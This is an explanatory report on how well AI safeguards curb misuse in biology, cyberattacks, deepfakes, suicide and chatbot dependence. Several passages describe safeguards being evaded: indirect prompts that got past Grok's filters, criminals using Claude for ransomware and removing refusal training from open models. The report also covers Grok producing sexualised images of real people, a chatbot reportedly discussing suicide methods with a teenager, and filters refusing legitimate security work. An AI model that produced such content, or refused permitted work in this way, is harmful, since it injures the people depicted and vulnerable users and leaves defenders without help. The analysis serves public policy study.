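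The arithmetic is right, but it also shows how small improvements build up. Seven steps at 50% give a 0.8% chance of success. If AI raised every step to 60%, the chance would be 2.8%, more than three times as high. An obstacle at one physical step can more than cancel that gain. If the other six steps stayed at 60% but some control on materials cut the seventh to 5%, the chance of success would fall to about 0.2%, lower than before AI. Real attackers can retry a failed step, as Active Site's participants did, so their true odds are higher, but the example still shows why an obstacle that AI can't help with matters.

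For biology, the leading candidate for a safeguard is screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe the purchase as the point where a digital design becomes physical material. They trace the concern partly to 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the purchase adequately. Unlike a chatbot's filter, screening also works against attackers who never use AI.

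Until recently, American screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary. On November 5, 2026, the US government issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reactions gathered by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the standards agency responsible would have the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder, but criticised its vague terms and its exemption of the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA, and that the rules do not cover machines already in use. She also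 wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

The largest gap is that the policy doesn't apply to anyone without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the gap with an existing bill, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in January 2026, that would cover private buyers. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Union is considering compulsory screening with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. China and India have no national policy, although the largest Chinese suppliers have joined an industry screening scheme. Mehta and Hopkins calculate that an American requirement could still cover about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers.

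The forecasts don't fully support either side. The experts put the risk almost back at the baseline only when they assumed both safeguards and DNA screening, so their forecasts don't support the claim that filters alone remove most of the added risk. They also put the risk in the influenza scenario at four times the baseline, which suggests they didn't think physical obstacles would stop nearly everyone regardless. For lone novices, the Active Site trial supports the argument that physical obstacles matter more, since even models with their filters off gave little help. That argument will weaken if models give better advice or laboratories become more automated. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had institutions behind them, and some probably had the viruses too, so screening DNA orders would not have changed much. Limits on the model were among the few controls left.

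Researchers could test the dispute more directly by adding a third group, using AI with classifiers, to the next laboratory trial. Active Site compared AI without classifiers to the internet alone, so its results show only the most help that safeguards could remove. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measured how well different set-ups withheld hazardous biology help while leaving ordinary help intact, but it judged written answers instead of laboratory work. Two set-ups based on Claude Opus met a standard fixed in advance, but a follow-up analysis found that the filters added after the model contributed nothing beyond what the model already did. No set-up based on Gemini 2.5 Flash met it. The benefit of an extra filter probably depends on the model behind it and on whether the user is trying a jailbreak.

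### Chemical attacks

The evidence on chemical weapons is more limited. Active Site tested biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about epidemics, and screening DNA orders does nothing to control chemicals. FAR.AI did include chemistry in its jailbreak test, and found that Grok and Gemini were much easier to jailbreak there than in biology.

Larger trials could fill some of this gap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial comparing a pre-release frontier model with ordinary internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-specialists. That averages about 44 teams for each of the three experimental groups in each field, fewer than in either half of Active Site's trial. Even a study of this size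 would be unlikely to detect any but large effects in a single field.

### Biological AI tools without safeguards

Besides chatbots, attackers could use biological design tools, the specialised AI that scientists use to propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Only 3% of these tools had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 13 tools as high-risk and in need of immediate action. Eight of those are open-source, so their developers can't add access controls to copies that people already have.

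Biological design tools used to be hard to use, which limited their misuse. This barrier is weakening. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that general-purpose AI agents can now run some design workflows with little supervision. More people can therefore use the tools, and experts can test many more designs than before. When a closed-weight chatbot operates the tool, the chatbot's developer has a chance to notice misuse and refuse, which makes the chatbot's safeguards more valuable than the laboratory trials suggest. Those safeguards do not affect an expert who runs the tool directly.

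DNA screening could catch a dangerous design when someone orders the DNA. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to generate sequences that evade screening, and that checks based on lists of known threats may soon be obsolete. They recommend building on the tests that the US standards agency is developing, which measure what a screening tool can detect, because without such tests a legal requirement to screen could become a paperwork exercise.

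## Do safeguards reduce cyberattacks?

Preventing cyberattacks depends more on safeguards in the AI model itself than preventing biological attacks does. Making a biological weapon requires materials that governments can control. A cyberattack consists almost entirely of writing and running software, which AI models do well, and there is no supplier to screen orders. But hacking is also the field where filters have the most trouble distinguishing harmful requests from useful ones.

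### Why filters struggle with hacking

A security engineer who wants to repair a program and an attacker who wants to break into it search for the same flaws in the same way. They differ in what they do after finding a flaw, and a classifier has no information about that when it screens the request.

The government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 illustrates the problem. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the supposed jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which the company argued defenders do every day. The government's letter gave no details, so the public has only Anthropic's account. Still, the same request would give an attacker a list of flaws.

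AI agents make filtering harder still. An agent works through many small actions, such as logging in, reading files and copying data, that administrators also perform all day. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters are designed on the assumption that harm will show up in a single request or answer, but an agent can do harm through a sequence of steps that each look innocent. According to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, the suspected Chinese group behind the 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations had AI agents carry out 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in fewer than seven times.

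Criminals can also profit when most of their attacks fail. A novice making a chemical weapon needs most of an AI's answers to be right, but a thief who tries thousands of targets needs only a few successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated attempt costs $1 and a successful one brings in $5,000. If 1% of attempts succeed, the thief takes in $50 for every dollar spent. A safeguard that prevents nine out of ten successes would cut that to $5, which is still profitable. To make the attacks unprofitable, it would have to prevent more than 98% of successes or raise the cost of each attempt.

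### Tiered access and Project Glasswing

Developers cannot tell a request's purpose from the request itself, so they have turned to tiered access, which depends on evidence about who is asking. Anthropic took this furthest in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public and gave access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain code that much of the internet depends on.

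Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Some results supported this caution. In a search that cost about $20,000, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, it produced a working attack 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous best model. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that the Firefox test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, and that most successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed.

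Understanding AI also suggested commercial reasons for holding the model back. Anthropic was short of computing power, Mythos Preview cost five times as much to use as its predecessor, and a limited release made it harder for competitors to copy. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He may be partly right about finding flaws, since Anthropic says many public models can already find large numbers of them. But there is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting them. AISI reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

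### What the partners found and repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in one month. Companies that controlled their own code could fix flaws quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

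Open-source software was much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and on May 22 published what had become of the serious flaws.

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own count | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, according to those checks | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
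| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

A person has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix exists and write the report. Maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The count of fixes was also low because most reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

The situation had improved only a little by about the start of September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic had reported less than 10% of them to maintainers and listed 202 as fixed. Its dashboard showed 421 fixes, which Garrity could not reconcile with the 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

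Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings (245) than maintainers had fixed. But those 245 are about 9% of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger, roughly the share of false findings its claim implies. The 91.4% figure could still fall, since maintainers had yet to settle most of the other cases.

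### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to the public. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

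The two statements are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic gave up precision. In the June 2 announcement, it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, and they blocked harmless questions too. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the filters, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive security tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

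Glasswing members received the less restricted Mythos 5. Other security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which removes some filters for work such as testing a client's defences. CyberScoop reported that Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers Fable 5's blocked questions, could reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known flaws from a general description when the filters were off, but only 1% when they were on.

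Anthropic was not the only company with such abilities. CyberScoop named OpenAI's Daybreak alongside Mythos as a system that could let even low-level criminals do great damage. When Glasswing began, the developer Simon Willison said OpenAI should be involved too, because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. Restricting access to one company's model helps only as long as that model is ahead of its competitors.

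### How much a head start is worth

The value of that lead depends on how quickly defenders use it. In an invented example, defenders know of 1,000 flaws and repair 15% of those remaining each month. After one month, 850 are left, and after two, about 720. In general, if they repair a share r each month, the share left after m months is

(1 − r)ᵐ.

After five months, 44% of the flaws (0.85⁵), or 444, remain for attackers who obtain an equally good model. The table shows the share left at this rate and at two others.

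| Repaired each month | Left after 2 months | Left after 5 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 72% | 44% | 14% |
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 78% |

A company that maintains its own code might achieve the repair rate in the top row, but open-source projects were closer to the bottom row. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that by May 22 maintainers had repaired 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had told them about. If the total had reached 202 by the start of September, they were repairing about 2% of the remaining flaws a month. Using Anthropic's higher figure of 421, the rate would be about 7%.

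Even a good repair rate can leave an organisation exposed, because an attacker needs only one way in. If 15% of the remaining flaws were repaired at random each month, an organisation whose software began with three such flaws would have an 83% chance of still having at least one after five months and a 37% chance after a year. Users also have to install the repairs, which the calculation leaves out.

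The head start may be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* cites AISI's estimate that AI's offensive skill was doubling about every four months in the spring of 2026. At that pace, models would be more than twice as capable after five months and would find flaws that Mythos Preview had missed, so defenders would have a growing list of flaws to fix.

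Rushing out updates can also cause disruption. A wave of outages in November affected Microsoft's services, banks and American air traffic control, and many people blamed hackers. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributed the outages largely to organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI-assisted attacks.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted attacks increased while defenders were making these repairs. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software originally written for security testing, in which several AI agents probe a network. They ran it on cheap open models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

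ARTEX is the best known of these tools, and attackers have used it since at least August. It can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, the FBI said in November that attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours in some intrusions, and had taken the personal data of about 67,000 people in one campaign against South Korean financial institutions. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, no longer hosts the original, but copies still circulate. The security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 online services running ARTEX or similar tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

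On December 5, the FBI warned that such campaigns had hit government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It named no victims but described ARTEX as part of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to enter an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants, according to a New York Times story cited in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. China denies the allegation, and American agencies have not confirmed it.

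Developers have also reported cases in which criminals got past safeguards. People with little technical skill used Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it online for $400 to $1,200. Bloomberg reported in February that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of Mexican taxpayer and voter records.

Project Glasswing could have done little about the autumn attacks. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new. The attackers used leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, problems an organisation can fix without AI. The pattern was similar before the rise. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the use of a stolen account, according to NCSC figures reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations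 already had’*. AI's marginal risk in these attacks came from making them faster and cheaper, while Glasswing and the strictest filters deal mainly with the rare skill of finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

In November, governments and companies had to install urgent updates after people using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

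### What the attack reports cannot show

The rise in AI-assisted attacks does not show that safeguards have failed, because attacks might have risen further without them. Suppose the police recorded a rise from 100 attacks a month to 300. The safeguards prevented 200 attacks a month if the total would otherwise have reached 500, but none if it would have reached 300 anyway.

During the same months, ARTEX spread, open models improved, and frontier models became more capable while their filters changed. Investigators also got better at recognising these attacks. ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's records, and the FBI has published that clue, so part of any later increase in recorded attacks may come from people knowing what to look for. Attacks may also go uncounted if the attackers remove the name.

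A developer's threat report covers only the misuse that the company detected on its own service. It leaves out the attackers the company missed and those who gave up and went elsewhere.

Attackers' choice of models is ambiguous evidence of whether safeguards work. If they prefer open models because commercial ones refuse their requests, safeguards are hindering them, since the best open models are weaker. But they may prefer open models only because they are cheaper. Amazon's decoy systems recorded attackers looking for keys to commercial AI services, so some evidently still wanted those models despite the filters. Stolen keys also defeat some account controls, because a developer who bans the account punishes the victim of the theft.

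Researchers could learn more from captured copies of these tools. Records of which models the attackers tried, how often each model refused and what the attackers did next would show whether a refusal ended an attack or only delayed it by a few minutes.

### Should developers teach AI to hack?

Zhuo and colleagues argue that keeping offensive skill out of AI leaves defenders unprepared. For more than a decade, they write, the shortage of skilled hackers protected most organisations, because nobody would spend months breaking into a small company. AI agents remove that protection. Filtering training data doesn't help much, since a model that writes and reasons about code well can work out an attack it never read about. Attackers can strip refusal training from an open-weight model, and access rules do nothing once someone copies a restricted model.

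They therefore want researchers to build AI agents that can attack, so defenders can learn which weaknesses criminals will target. Developers would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges, which are isolated practice networks, and use what they learn to train other agents that can only defend. Rapid progress supports their case. In February 2026, they listed a best score of 28.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

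Restrictions also hinder defenders. Models refused many legitimate requests in the student defence competition, and Hugging Face lost time when its usual model would not help investigate a break-in. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Eric Rescorla (2026) rates the safeguards on hosted models as only "modestly effective" and thinks the current situation favours attackers. He recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse, because skilled attackers can always turn to open models.

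If restricted models leak, as Zhuo and colleagues say, then the AI agents they propose training to attack could leak from a cyber range too. That might be worse than a leaked chatbot, because the developers would have deliberately made the agent good at hacking. Their proposal is most convincing for abilities that attackers already have, since a leak would then add little. It is less convincing for a model well ahead of anything attackers can get, which is the kind that Anthropic restricted.

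Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that the obstacles for defenders are mostly organisational. A hospital or a bank cannot let an AI agent act unchecked on live systems because it might break something, which attackers don't care about. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to automate the least risky actions first, often by having AI advise a person. The FBI is somewhat bolder and wants systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decisions afterwards.

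Glasswing's results support Chismon more than Zhuo and colleagues. Its members had an excellent offensive model, but the open-source projects it examined could not repair flaws as fast as it found them. Teaching more AI systems to attack would add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws unless someone also paid for repairs. Anthropic has begun moving its support towards repairs, and many of its partners now use Mythos to write fixes.

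Defenders outside the programme have a stronger complaint. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, but Project Glasswing had about 200 members in June. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains popular software may face attackers who have good open models, while using a commercial model that refuses to help. Admitting more members would leave fewer defenders without these tools, but someone could steal access from any new member.

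## Do safeguards protect people from deepfakes, self-harm and dependence?

A hacker refused by one model can switch to another, but many of the harms AI does to ordinary people happen inside a single company's product. An image generator may make fake nude images of strangers, or a chatbot may agree with a user's delusions. These harms are already common, and the company can see them and change the product's design.

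### Grok's edited photographs

Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (then called xAI), has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests surged on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

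They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of children. From this sample, CCDH estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Because the sample contained only 101 images of that kind, sampling error alone means the total for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

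CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexual, and neither estimate shows who had consented. Both cover only what Grok posted publicly. Grok made 10 billion images a month in early 2026, according to SpaceX stock market filings cited in The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*. At that rate, the public images were well under 1% of its output.

On January 8, X limited Grok's image-making on the platform to paying subscribers, which sharply reduced the number of images. Payment details might make abusers easier to identify, but the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Subscribers could still undress people in images, and Futurism noted that Grok's website did this for free. About a week later, X stopped Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger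 and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule did not cover Grok's own app or website.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%), but the samples were small enough that the drop could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all the same or nearly identical prompts, so they already had safeguards that blocked such requests.

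By June, Grok's newer filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, researchers told WIRED, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). But WIRED still found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's site. Users often avoided the filters by describing a scene indirectly.

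An Amsterdam court issued an order against xAI and X on March 26, after a test that month produced a sexualised video of a real person, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported. On June 11, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards and broken federal privacy law. The companies argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts, but the commissioner disagreed, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). He advised the companies to suspend the tool until it was safe, and they refused.

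Ofcom, the British regulator, was still deciding in October 2026 whether X had broken the law. It cannot investigate images that people create in the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. SpaceXAI nevertheless agreed to block images of real people in revealing clothing in Grok, and later blocked pornographic images for users with British internet addresses.

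Hardly anyone has a good reason to digitally undress a real person in a photograph, so developers can make filters against it strict without the false alarms that biologists get from weapons filters.

Filters do nothing about "nudification" sites, which exist to make such images. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or images of child sexual abuse, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten leading sites were still online on the day the ban began. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The European Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep these tools off their services, according to its *EU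 ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Going through these companies could work better than pursuing each site, because most people reach the apps through app stores and search engines.

### Suicidal and delusional conversations

A chatbot that refuses to talk about suicide may leave someone without the help they need, so developers train it to take the person seriously, avoid confirming delusions and direct them to a crisis line or someone they trust. When ChatGPT detects acute distress, it can also pass the conversation to a slower reasoning model, which applies the safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

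OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often sensitive conversations happen and how the model's answers changed after retraining with advice from more than 170 clinicians. The table gives its results. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fewer bad answers, rated by clinicians | Good answers before, automated test | Good answers after |
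|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. These estimates are rough because detecting such rare conversations produces many false alarms. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers in real traffic fell by 65% for psychosis and suicide and by about 80% for attachment.

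The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the new tests for psychosis and attachment around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the old model was bound to score low on them. The clinicians also agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, which makes a score of 97% hard to interpret. All of these figures measure ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI has not shown whether fewer users harmed themselves.

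Chatbot safeguards are particularly weak in long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew longer, and that its classifiers sometimes missed dangerous content because they underestimated how serious it was. After the October retraining, the company reported more than 95% reliability on a set of long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. However, in November 2025, the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory reported that leading chatbots handled explicit single messages about suicide fairly well but missed warning signs scattered through longer exchanges.

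Lawsuits have drawn attention to several deaths, but their claims are unproven. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and later give a harmful answer. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, agreed to settle several families' claims, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, so those claims will not go to trial.

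### Age checks, time limits and break reminders

Emotional dependence is harder to filter because it can develop without any single message being harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as intense craving, submission and persistent negative feelings, and notes that its signs are more common among heavy users. Developers have mostly responded by limiting who can use a chatbot and for how long.

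Age limits need a way to tell who is a child. Many children give a false date of birth, so OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026. A model estimates a user's age from signals such as the time of day they are active and how long the account has existed. If the user appears to be under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version that restricts sexual and violent material.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It restricts 90 minors and 45 adults, and misses 10 minors. A third of the people it restricts are adults, whereas 99% of the alarms in the earlier weapons example were false. Those adults can correct the mistake with a selfie or an identity document, but they lose some privacy by doing so.

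Since September 2025, OpenAI has also let parents link their account to a teenager's. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive a warning if the system detects acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations. These controls help families in which the teenager agrees to the link. The teenager can unlink the account, though the parent will be notified. For users of any age, ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions.

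Character.AI went further in October 2025, announcing that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters starting November 25. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day. They can still use the service to make stories and videos. The ban addresses the harm more directly than a reminder does, but it depends on the company recognising who is under 18.

California turned some of these measures into law. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would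 have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms. He argued that the bill could amount to banning minors from using such tools.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether break reminders, time limits or age limits on chatbots change how much people use them or how they feel. The nearest evidence is about chatbot use itself. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice and found that greater chatbot use was associated with less in-person contact, which in turn was associated with lower wellbeing. Leaving out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey did not change the result. But the study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot more or less, so something else in people's lives might explain both the chatbot use and the reduced contact.

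A poorly designed limit might also do harm. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, found that a wellbeing app called Flourish improved students' positive moods over six weeks compared with a control group. Participants used the app about three and a half days a week, more than the two the researchers had asked for. A strict cap on all chatbots could remove benefits like these. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analysed posts in which people described a sense of loss and of being manipulated when a company changed the behaviour of a chatbot they were attached to. A sudden ban would probably do the most harm to the most dependent users.

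Limiting only dependent users would require a way to identify them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing questionnaires on AI dependence did not match participants' own accounts of whether they were dependent. It also found that people who felt dependent differed in how often they used chatbots and how much they valued the chatbot's validation. A time limit restricts only the amount of use, but a company could also reduce the validation, for example by training its model to flatter users less.

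### When should a company call the police?

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed a parent and a half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at a secondary school. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for conversations about gun violence. It banned the account but did not tell the police, and the shooter opened a second account.

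OpenAI does not dispute those facts. The rest of the account comes from lawsuits. British Columbia's complaint alleges that the staff who reviewed the conversations judged the shooter a credible risk and recommended contacting the authorities, but that the company's leaders declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported that survivors who sued on September 2 called this a "conscious decision". OpenAI says it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims*. Nobody can be sure that a police visit in 2025 would have prevented the attack.

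"Imminent" is a poor standard for a chatbot company. It suits an emergency call, where the caller may be about to act, but a chatbot can record someone's plans over months. American law has long treated therapists differently. Since the *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976, a California therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient, while a company may have only messages that could be fiction, research or a joke.

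A lower threshold for reporting users to the police means more mistaken reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers flag 1,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and that two of those users would go on to attack someone. If the company reports all 1,000, police will investigate 998 people who would not have attacked anyone. If it reports only the 20 who name a target and describe preparations, it might catch one of the two attackers. Police visits can frighten or endanger people in a mental health crisis, and users who fear being reported may stop confiding in the chatbot. Citing privacy, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

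After the shooting, the Canadian government demanded changes, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the company committed to notifying authorities about credible threats. This promise is voluntary. The privacy policy for Canadian users lets OpenAI share data with governments to protect the public but does not require it to. British Columbia's suit and 37 others in the United States could lead a court to impose a duty, but none had done so when the province sued.

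Companies also need to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location, according to the province's complaint. Checking new accounts against such details could catch some banned users.

### Can safeguards compete with engagement?

People who expect safeguards to work best on these harms can cite Grok as evidence. Requests to undress real people are easy to recognise, competitors refused them from the start, and Grok's public account stopped producing such images in bulk soon after X changed the rules. OpenAI's retraining also suggests that developers can improve a chatbot's answers to distressed people without refusing to talk to them.

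Critics reply that the companies chose not to act. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, says Musk "knowingly added a perverse feature" to his platform. According to The Decoder, two former xAI employees estimate that well over half of Grok's traffic involves adult content, and the company reportedly knew about the images of real people for weeks but acted only under pressure from regulators. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X also filed three risk reports under that law without assessing Grok. She asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has.

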